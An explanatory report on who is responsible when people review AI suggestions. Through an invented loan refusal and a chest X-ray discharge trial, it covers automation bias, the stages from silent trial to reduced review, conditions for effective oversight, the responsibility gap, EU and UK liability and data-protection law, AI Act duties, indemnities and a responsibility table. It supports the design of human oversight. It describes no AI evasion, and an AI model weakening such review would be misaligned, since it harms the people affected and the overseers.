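# Human review of AI suggestions and who is responsible for the decisions

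## Who decides and who answers when a person reviews an AI suggestion

Banks, hospitals and software companies use AI systems that suggest decisions, and a person, the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it in its own decisions. Many deployers start by having a reviewer check every suggestion, then check fewer as evidence accumulates that the system works. Review protects people only if the reviewer can catch and correct mistakes, but an organisation can hold a reviewer responsible for mistakes she had no real chance to catch.

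### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman who runs an ice-cream kiosk asks her bank for a loan to buy a second site. The bank uses a credit-assessment system bought from a software company. The system finds no deposits in January and February and recommends refusal, giving "unstable income" as the reason. This is a mistake, because the kiosk closes every winter, and three years of statements in the file show the same two empty months followed by a good summer. The loan officer's manager has set her a target of ninety files that day, which leaves about five minutes for each. She clicks "accept" without opening the statements. The refusal letter goes out that night, and ten days later someone else buys the site.

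Who is responsible depends on which of at least four meanings of the word is intended. One is role responsibility, which means the duties that come with a position. The officer has a duty to check files, and the manager has a duty to give her time to do it. The bank owes its applicants a proper decision. The developer should have tested its product on seasonal businesses or warned its customers that it had not.

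Causal responsibility is how much someone's actions affected the outcome, and researchers have tried to measure it. The officer's click affected the outcome because no letter would have gone out without it. The manager's target and the way the developer's software handles empty months also affected it.

Moral responsibility means being a fair target of praise or blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, separates it from causal responsibility with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she drops it because a fly in her eye makes her stumble, she causes the deaths, but nobody would normally condemn her for them. If she drops it on purpose, she is also morally responsible. On this account, moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, which can include giving an order.

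The chapter does not cover liability, which is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Liability depends on the country's law, which can impose it on a party that did nothing blameworthy.

All four can fall on different parties. Suppose the officer's screen shows only the recommendation, not the statements behind it. Two of her colleagues have warned the manager about seasonal businesses, but the manager has kept the target anyway. The law also makes the bank answer for its lending decisions, whoever makes them. In this case, the officer still has a duty to check the file, even though the error came from the developer's software. The manager deserves most of the blame, and the bank pays.

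*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and India's data protection act, the organisation in charge of the data remains accountable even when a reviewer approves an AI agent's proposal. It treats human oversight as a control that the organisation must put in place. In the book's example, a bank officer who faced three hundred proposals a day had approved the freezes that an AI agent proposed. At that pace, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes approval close to automatic. The reviewer then becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The book offers its view of accountability as a proposition and not as settled law, because no court has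 yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviewed its actions.

### What a person can still change at each stage

The loan officer had a chance to stop the letter. Whether a reviewer gets that chance depends on how much decision-making the organisation has handed to the system.

| Stage | What happens to an AI suggestion | What a person can still change before harm |
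|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system records it, and nobody who decides sees it | Everything: the officer decides unaided, and the bank can still drop the system |
| Prior approval | It waits until the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it | The decision itself |
| After-the-fact review of every case | It takes effect, and a reviewer looks at it later | Any decision whose harm comes later than the review |
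| Sampled review | It takes effect, and a reviewer later looks at some cases | The same, but only for cases in the sample |
| No routine review | It takes effect, and people look only after an alarm or a complaint | A single decision only if the alarm comes in time; otherwise only how the system treats later cases |

People in the field often call prior approval "human in the loop" and after-the-fact review "human on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the second by what happens when nobody intervenes, so a simple test is whether decisions are still made without the reviewer. If the loan officer is off sick under prior approval, the files pile up. Under after-the-fact review, the letters go out as usual, and her job is to correct what has already happened. This difference matters for blame because, according to the paper, a reviewer who watches and lets a decision stand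 makes no causal difference to it when the process does not require her consent. She may still have failed in her duty, and the kiosk owner could fairly reply that one phone call would have saved the site.

How much harm a later review can prevent depends on how soon the harm follows the decision. The kiosk owner lost the site after ten days, so a reviewer who read her file within a week could have withdrawn the refusal in time. A reviewer may have only minutes to stop a payment to a fraudster.

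As checking moves later, the power to prevent harm shifts from the reviewer to whoever can change the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, where someone overrides a single output, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, where someone watches many cases and retrains the system or reorganises the work. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A loan officer who reads a monthly sample can do little for the people already in it, but she can do much more for next month's applicants if someone with the authority to change the system acts on her findings.

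Organisations need not go through the stages in order. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe silent, in-the-loop, on-the-loop and automated use in hospitals, and point out that prior approval may remain the right long-term arrangement for many tasks. One organisation can also be at several stages at once. A sample policy in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a software protocol, only records outputs in shadow mode (another name for a silent trial) and requires full review of every case during the trial period. After that, it requires full review for high-stakes tasks and for outputs with a confidence score below 0.70, spot checks for those between 0.70 and 0.85, and sampling or no review for the rest. These thresholds are only examples, and each organisation can choose its own.

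*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI used to run computer services, treats each promotion to a later stage as reversible. If unsupported actions become more common, or if the data the system receives about its surroundings change, the operator should return the system to shadow mode until new evidence justifies another promotion.

### Control, knowledge and effective oversight

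Suppose the kiosk owner complains and the bank has to decide whether to reprimand the officer. Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had adequate control over what she did, and she must have known enough to be held accountable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

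Control seems easier to establish here than knowledge, since the officer had a working reject button but did not know that the kiosk closes in winter. Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule and is still responsible, because a driver ought to know it. Similarly, whether the officer ought to have opened the statements depends on what her role required, and her manager had designed the role to allow five minutes a file. The people who design a reviewer's job therefore partly determine what she can later be blamed for.

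*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes what happens when a person is still responsible for a judgment but lacks the knowledge to assess it. A scientist refereeing a paper submits objections that a language model wrote and that she can't evaluate or defend. She is formally answerable for the review, but no one is prepared to vouch for its content. Ye calls this "unowned judgment". The loan officer is in the same position if the kiosk owner calls to ask why and she can only read out "unstable income".

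In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) turn the philosophers' conditions into requirements for the reviewer's job. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The loan officer needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The amount she needs depends on the setting. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing university applications may need only the freedom to disregard the system's output and report problems to the provider. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a choice that the organisation ignores by default. An option can be unattractive and still be real, so if the loan officer has to do twenty minutes of paperwork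 to reject a suggestion, she still has causal power, though she will probably use it less. She has no causal power if every rejection goes to a committee that always restores the system's recommendation.

She also needs epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. She must know that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on any course open to her and then carry it out. She can lose it if she is exhausted or if the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The last condition is fitting intentions, which means she has to want to do the job properly. A racist who reviews university admissions may have power, knowledge and self-control but use them to overrule the system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly.

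On this account, a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and she is an effective reviewer exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If an officer meant well but could not review effectively, she must have lacked power, knowledge or self-control, so she was not morally responsible for the failure. A bank that admits its review could never have worked therefore has no grounds for blaming an officer who tried. Real cases will be less clear, because effectiveness comes in degrees and what counts as "sufficient" knowledge depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating their account of responsibility as a blueprint for law.

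Their definition describes the position a reviewer is in, not the results of her reviews. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An officer could meet all four conditions and still miss the same kind of error for months. Her oversight would then count as effective under the first definition but not under Gaube and colleagues' standard.

There is some evidence that how responsible people feel depends on the choices they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation showed six possible actions, and an AI system let participants choose from six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. Participants could also reject every action, but this could not resolve the situation. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever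 they chose. Participants with one selectable action felt less morally responsible than those in the other groups, and there was no significant difference between those with two, four and six. A second selectable action therefore seems to matter more than a fifth or sixth. However, the experiment measured feelings about a simulated crash, and how responsible a reviewer feels may not match how responsible they are.

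### Matthias's responsibility gap

Everything so far assumes that somebody is the right person to blame, even if an organisation picks the wrong one. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) disputes that for machines that learn. The argument goes like this:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible only if that person had control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely and having suitable alternatives to choose from.
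2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. Learning machines upset this arrangement. Their rules can change during operation, nobody can read off what a neural network has stored, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors.
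4. In a growing number of situations no human expert can supervise the machine as it runs. It may have better information than the expert or work too fast, or supervision may cost too much.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

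In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation.

In a footnote, Matthias rejects review by a person as a solution. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that if every machine could have an expert to verify its diagnoses, nobody would need the machine. This overlooks that checking a suggestion can take much less work than reaching a decision from scratch, so a bank may sensibly want both the system and the loan officer. But the officer saves work only by doing less than a full assessment, and the less she does, the weaker her control and knowledge become. The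 fourth premise therefore still applies at the loan desk, in the form of a five-minute target.

Other steps are also open to doubt. If the developer stops the credit system from learning after delivery, part of the third premise no longer holds, although the network remains just as hard to interpret. Matthias also treats moral responsibility and liability together for most of the paper. The first premise is plausible for blame but much less so for liability, since the law already makes some people liable without fault.

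### Assigning and sharing responsibility

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the literature since then as ranging from fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. The main reply to Matthias is that institutions can assign responsibility, or several parties can share it, even when nobody controlled the act that did the damage.

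The reply has to reject the premise about control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* does so with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy but drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. She couldn't control the car at that moment, but most people would still hold her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to take it. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the civilians it kills, since such deaths are foreseeable even if no particular death is. A bank that installs a credit system likewise knows the system will sometimes refuse good applicants. But the bank chose to use the system and the loan officer did not, so the argument applies more easily to the bank than to her.

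Sharing responsibility addresses a different worry, that too many people are involved for anyone to be responsible. The chapter's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was faulty. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. In Sterz and colleagues' account, too, the reviewer and the deployer are both responsible for a risk if both had power, knowledge and self-control with regard to it.

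Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) go further in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which discusses AI agents that act for long stretches without approval. They argue that the person who sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Answering here means explaining and justifying, and she is to blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she had that opportunity earlier, when she could still take precautions against that type of harm. They also argue that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so holding one party responsible does not leave less responsibility for another. On this view, the manager at the bank would owe the kiosk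 owner a full account of the five-minute target, and the developer would owe her a full account of the winter months.

These replies do not cover every case. The argument from risk-taking applies only when the harm was foreseeable, and the handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen it. Baum and colleagues' strict answerability covers such cases, but it guarantees only an explanation.

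*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about group decisions in which several people judge the options against several criteria, as a hiring panel does. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and avoids what they call fragmentation of responsibility, a single person determines the outcome. The theorem does not settle the case of a bank where software recommends and an officer approves, because that is not a panel of this kind. But it gives reason to doubt that a group can always share a decision and keep responsibility for it both complete and undivided.

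The handbook chapter argues that even a real gap in responsibility need not be a disaster, because a programmer can often stop an error from recurring without anyone being punished. That helps next winter's applicants, but the kiosk owner wants compensation for her lost site. Baum and colleagues identify parties she could make a claim against and leave open who should pay her and how.

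## Settling responsibility before a trial starts

Liability determines whether anyone has to pay the kiosk owner for her lost site, and a victim may get nothing even when several people behaved badly. The organisations in a trial can agree beforehand how to split the cost, but they have far less freedom to limit what an injured person can claim.

Courts compensate bodily injury more readily than lost business, so a hospital makes a better test case than a bank. Suppose a hospital emergency department in an EU country wants to try a system that reads chest X-rays and suggests which patients can go home. One evening the system marks a man's X-ray as clear, the radiologist on duty approves the suggestion, and he goes home with a collapsed lung that gets worse overnight.

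### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim in England, a patient must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused his injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable practitioner in the circumstances. Since *Bolam* (1957), a doctor has usually met it by acting as a responsible body of doctors would, although *Bolitho* (1997) allows a judge to reject a professional practice that has no logical basis. Courts elsewhere in Europe word their tests differently but also generally look for fault and causation.

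A court would ask what a reasonable radiologist would have done with this X-ray, this suggestion and whatever the hospital had told her about the system's weaknesses. Her approval of the suggestion is therefore neither a defence nor an admission. If any competent colleague would have seen the collapsed lung, it doesn't help her that the software missed it too. Overriding a correct suggestion can also be negligent. Doctors don't yet have an established way of using a new system, so a written procedure for the system's trial gives the court something to measure her conduct against. Having followed the procedure helps her if it was reasonable.

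In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, an English case from long before these systems, a junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. He asked a senior registrar to check an X-ray of the catheter, but the registrar missed the mistake. The misplaced catheter made the oxygen readings too low, so staff gave the baby too much oxygen. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held the junior to the standard of his post despite his inexperience, and found that he had met it by asking for the check. It found the registrar negligent. Two of the judges added that a health authority could be directly liable for failing to provide sufficiently skilled and experienced staff.

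If the AI system is in the junior's position, the radiologist is in the registrar's, so she is the obvious person to sue over a mistake she could have seen. But the judges' remark about staffing supports a separate claim against the hospital if it gave her more X-rays than anyone could check.

On appeal, the House of Lords ordered a new trial in *Wilsher* in 1988 because too much oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the child's blindness. Our patient would likewise have to prove that a careful review would have made a difference. If the collapse was too small for anyone to see on that X-ray, the radiologist's carelessness did not cause his injury.

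Her approval may also help the developer. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin based the manufacturer's duty partly on there being no reasonable possibility that anyone would examine the product before it reached the consumer. A developer can argue that the radiologist was there to make that examination. English courts have since asked whether the manufacturer could reasonably expect someone to make it, so the argument is weak if the developer knew that reviewers had a few seconds per image.

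### Employer liability and product liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. The patient can therefore usually claim from the hospital without suing the radiologist. But vicarious liability requires an employee who did something wrong, and software is not an employee. If the radiologist acted reasonably, the patient has to show that the hospital itself was at fault, for instance in how it chose the system or staffed the review.

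An employer that pays damages for an employee's mistake may be able to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the son. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, but their agreement did not change the law. A hospital that wants radiologists to take part in a trial can promise in writing not to reclaim damages from anyone who followed the review procedure.

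Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not at fault. The EU's original directive dates from 1985, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it covered software. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

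Under the revised directive, a reviewer's approval matters much less. If a defect and somebody else's carelessness both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, and can then try to recover a share from the careless party. The developer of the X-ray system therefore could not reduce the patient's claim by blaming the radiologist. It could still argue that the system was not defective, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the instructions told users to expect some missed cases. The directive also makes a defect easier to prove, because a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.

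Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of drugs or medical devices generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. The doctrine could protect an AI developer that clearly warned doctors about its system's limitations, but it is not a defense to a claim that the design itself was defective.

None of this helps the kiosk owner much. The revised directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a lost business opportunity. In negligence cases, English courts are also reluctant to compensate financial loss on its own, unless the defendant took on a responsibility to protect the claimant from it. She would have a better claim under data protection law.

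### When a person's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Where consent or a contract is the basis, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

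The Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for the bank to argue that the loan officer's click keeps it outside Article 22 because a person made the decision. Its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

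The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation it usually did not have, while the agency that had it could refuse to give it.

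SCHUFA was a separate company sending scores to lenders, whereas the kiosk owner's bank runs the software itself. The court's reasoning still seems to apply, because a recommendation that officers accept almost automatically decides the case just as a score does. However, the judgment doesn't set a threshold. An officer might accept 98 per cent of suggestions because she never opens the file, or because she opens every file and the system is nearly always right, and a court can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. If the kiosk owner can show that the bank broke the GDPR and that she lost the site as a result, she can claim compensation under Article 82.

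The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar position in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the deployer to presume that the system makes the decisions and to organise oversight accordingly. It also warns against adding a person to deflect accountability. The document disclaims any legal interpretation, so a bank can use it as advice but not as a ruling.

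Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) think that Article 22 treats human involvement too simply. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, they borrow a distinction from the theory of computation to sort arrangements by how many "real queries" the person answers. A query is real if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries, and the person can only let the machine finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the person answers one real query at the end, and that answer is the output. In involved interaction, the person and the machine pass the work back and forth many times.

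Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which may offer a driver a single route to accept or reject, a list to choose from, or a conversation about when to travel and where to stop. The X-ray trial could take any of these forms. A radiologist who can only block a discharge has less say than one who can write her own reading. More interaction between the person and the system makes it easier to explain how a result came about but harder to say who was responsible for it. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable. If they are right, the hospital should decide which form it wants before its lawyers start assigning responsibility.

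Article 22 creates a jump in legal risk when a deployer that is reducing review step by step moves from prior approval to after-the-fact review. Under prior approval, a radiologist who actually reads the X-ray takes part in the decision. Under after-the-fact review, the patient may already be home when the radiologist looks at the X-ray, so the discharge is automated unless another doctor has made a real decision about it. If the discharge is automated, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that allows the practice.

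### The tests in Britain and California

Britain used to have the same rule but has now loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The act's provisions on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The act does not otherwise define "meaningful", though the government can add detail by regulation.

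Failing the test for meaningful human review has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British lender can automate most loan decisions if it tells applicants, lets them give their views and contest the result, and offers human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to health and other sensitive data, so a British hospital faces more serious consequences than a British bank if a court finds its review meaningless.

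California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, specify what counts as human involvement, which the British act leaves open. A person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody does this, the business is using automated decision-making technology. For significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or lending, it must then give notice, explain the logic on request and in many cases let people opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

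The loan officer would fail the Californian test because she accepted the suggestion without opening the statements. She would probably fail the British test too, though the bank would have more arguments there, such as that she could have opened them. California's rule applies to fewer hospitals and banks than its wording suggests because the state's privacy act exempts much of the data that federal health and financial privacy laws already cover.

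### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations set up review and divides the work between the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that need an outside body's approval, such as most software that reads X-rays, and systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

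Article 14 is mainly about the product. The European Commission's consolidated *Article 14* requires the developer to supply the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Reviewers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation and stop the system safely. The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out, and they must match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy.

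The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would be hard to call five minutes per file necessary support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately, to the developer first. Otherwise, it may organise its staff as it likes.

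Neither article puts a duty on the reviewer herself. They come close to the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, except that the law can require an organisation to give a reviewer power and knowledge but does not require her to care about the job. The articles also don't create a right to compensation. A breach may still help an injured patient's claim, because courts can treat it as evidence of negligence, and the revised Product Liability Directive lets them presume a defect if a product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.

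These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The postponement may last longer for some products. If the developer puts the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, later units are generally exempt from the new requirements until the design changes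 significantly.

Regulation 2026/1744 also softened a duty that already applies to all deployers, who must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital starting a trial this winter therefore can't rely on the act to ensure that its radiologists are competent reviewers or that the developer supplies a stop button. It can write the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 into its contract instead. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a longer period would be sensible because an injured person generally has three years to bring a product liability claim.

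### Who pays for harm during a test

The AI Act provides two ways to try a high-risk system on real cases before it goes on sale. One is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that a developer enters under a plan agreed with the authorities. Every member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027. The authority gives guidance, can suspend the testing if nobody can reduce a serious risk, and writes an exit report that the developer can use to help show compliance.

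Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a developer in a regulatory sandbox faces no administrative fines for breaching the act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It is still liable for any damage its experiments do to other people.

The other way is to test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under Article 60. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, says this framework starts on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council extended it to medical devices and several other regulated products. The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. According to the version of *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within thirty days, but only where national law provides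 for tacit approval. Elsewhere the developer has to wait for an authorisation. The test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

Patients in such a test have to give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. The consent form must also explain how to ask for the system's recommendation to be reversed or disregarded, according to the text of Article 61 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The man with the collapsed lung can use this right only if someone tells him about the suggestion before he leaves.

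Article 60 makes the developer liable "under applicable Union and national liability law" for damage caused during the test. This keeps the ordinary rules in place, so a patient seeking compensation still has to prove fault or a defect. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025, so national law governs how fault is proved. The article also does not relieve the hospital of liability for its own staff.

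It is unclear whether the revised Product Liability Directive covers an AI system during a test. The directive applies only to products that a manufacturer has placed on the market or put into service, and under the AI Act a proper real-world test does not count as placing a system on the market. But the directive has its own definitions, which include supply free of charge in the course of business, so a court could well decide that a trial copy qualifies. Until one does, a hospital can't be sure that its patients could claim compensation without proving fault.

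For medical devices, the EU's older rules on clinical investigations fill some of this gap. They still apply alongside Article 60, and they require member states to ensure that a system of insurance or a similar guarantee exists to compensate people injured by taking part. Article 60 requires a developer testing with a deployer to sign an agreement on their roles and responsibilities. The parties therefore have to settle these questions before the trial starts, as Utah did in its agreement on AI prescription renewals.

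### Vendor terms, indemnities and insurance

A developer's standard contract often describes the output as information for a professional, requires the customer to check it before acting, and caps the developer's liability at about a year's fees. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, made users responsible for evaluating output for accuracy, with human review as appropriate. A term like this shifts the cost of mistakes towards the customer, because the developer can answer any complaint by saying the customer should have caught the error.

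The law limits what such terms can do. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The Product Liability Directive likewise forbids a manufacturer to limit by contract what it owes an injured person. The hospital's contract with the developer also does not bind the patient, who never signed it.

Two businesses can decide which of them ultimately bears the cost by using an indemnity, a promise by one party to reimburse the other for a particular kind of loss. In the English case *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with its driver, on terms that made the customer responsible for claims arising from the driver's work. The driver negligently killed a man, and his widow got damages from the hire company. The Court of Appeal allowed the hire company to recover the money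 from the customer. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protected the widow's claim but did not stop the two companies from agreeing which of them would bear the cost.

A hospital that signs a developer's standard indemnity could end up paying for mistakes made by software it didn't build. It would do better to agree that each side bears the risks it can control. The developer would reimburse claims that arise from software errors or from weaknesses it knew about but didn't disclose, and the hospital would bear those that arise from missed checks, overloaded reviewers or use on patients outside the agreed group. Many cases will involve both kinds of failure, so the agreement also needs a default split and an independent expert to settle disputes.

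A start-up that has agreed to indemnify a hospital may be insolvent by the time a court awards damages, so hospitals ask developers for proof of insurance. The hospital should also read its own policy. Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that the customer took on only by contract, so the insurer may cover the radiologist's negligence but refuse to pay under an indemnity that the hospital gave the developer. Some policies now exclude AI by name. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

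Verification clauses cause particular trouble when a hospital reduces its review. Suppose the contract requires a qualified person to check every output, and after a good year the hospital starts checking only one in twenty. Every unchecked output now breaches the contract. The developer can refuse to honour its indemnity, and an insurer that priced the policy on full review may object. The hospital therefore needs written consent from both the developer and the insurer before each reduction in review.

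### A responsibility table for the X-ray trial

The table below shows a possible agreement for the invented hospital. The developer does not yet have approval to sell the system, so it runs the first two stages as a clinical investigation and a real-world test, which together may take at most a year. The later stages begin only after the system is lawfully on the market and the hospital has a legal basis for automated discharges. The agreement rules out using the system without routine review. The last column lists the party that ultimately bears the cost, whichever party the patient sues.

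| Stage | Selects cases | Approves | May halt | Reports incidents | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Hospital research lead, who includes every adult chest X-ray that fits the plan | Radiologist, who reads unaided and never sees the suggestion | Research lead or developer | Hospital to developer; developer to the authority | Hospital for its own readings; developer for damage from the software, such as a network failure |
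| Prior approval | Research lead, on the same rule, with an hourly limit for each radiologist | Named radiologist, for every discharge | Radiologist for a case or a whole shift; medical director, developer or authority for the trial | Radiologist to hospital the same day; then as above | Developer's trial insurance for software errors; hospital for missed checks and breaches of the hourly limit |
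| After-the-fact review of every case | Medical director, who lists the types of patient that qualify | Medical director for each type of patient; nobody for the single case | Any radiologist, which restores prior approval at once | Hospital to developer immediately, then to the authority | Developer for software errors; hospital for late reviews |
| Sampled review | Hospital statistician, who draws the sample at random | Medical director, for the sample size and the error limit | Any radiologist; medical director must halt if errors pass the limit | As for review of every case | Developer for software errors; hospital for its choice of sample and any failure to halt |

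The radiologist is no longer in the "approves" column after the second stage, so her liability should shrink accordingly. Under sampled review, she is responsible for the one in twenty X-rays in her sample. The medical director decided that nobody would review the rest, and the hospital is responsible for that decision. Unless the agreement says so plainly, the radiologist on duty may be held responsible for the unreviewed X-rays too, because her name is likely to be on the patient's file.

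Giving radiologists the power to halt the system means little if they are penalised for using it. A radiologist who stops it on a busy night creates a queue and may have to explain why to a manager. The agreement could protect her by treating any halt made in good faith as correct, even if the system turns out to have been working. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, so that patterns of disagreement inform monitoring and training. The same record could later help her in court, since it would show why she disagreed and what she could see at the time.

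Under the "pays" column, the parties still have an incentive to argue about causes. After the collapsed lung, the developer will blame the missed check and the hospital will blame the software, and each may hold back evidence that would settle the dispute. The agreement can have the trial insurer pay the patient first and sort out the shares afterwards, so that the dispute doesn't delay his money. It can also require both sides to preserve the X-ray, the software version, the suggestion as it appeared on the screen and the time the radiologist spent on it.

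## Testing the system silently before anyone sees its suggestions

The first stage in the hospital's agreement is a silent trial, in which nobody treating the patients sees the system's suggestions. The developer will already have tested the system on old X-rays, but good results there don't guarantee that it will work on this hospital's patients and equipment. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software for running silent trials in pathology laboratories, lists some of the ways a live system can fail. The system may miss eligible cases, fail to open an image, crash, or return a result too late to be useful.

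### How to run a silent trial

The developer first freezes the model, including the threshold at which a score triggers a flag. If the model changed halfway through, the results would combine data from two systems. Campanella and colleagues' software records the model version for each run and keeps a log that researchers can use to reconstruct what happened to each case.

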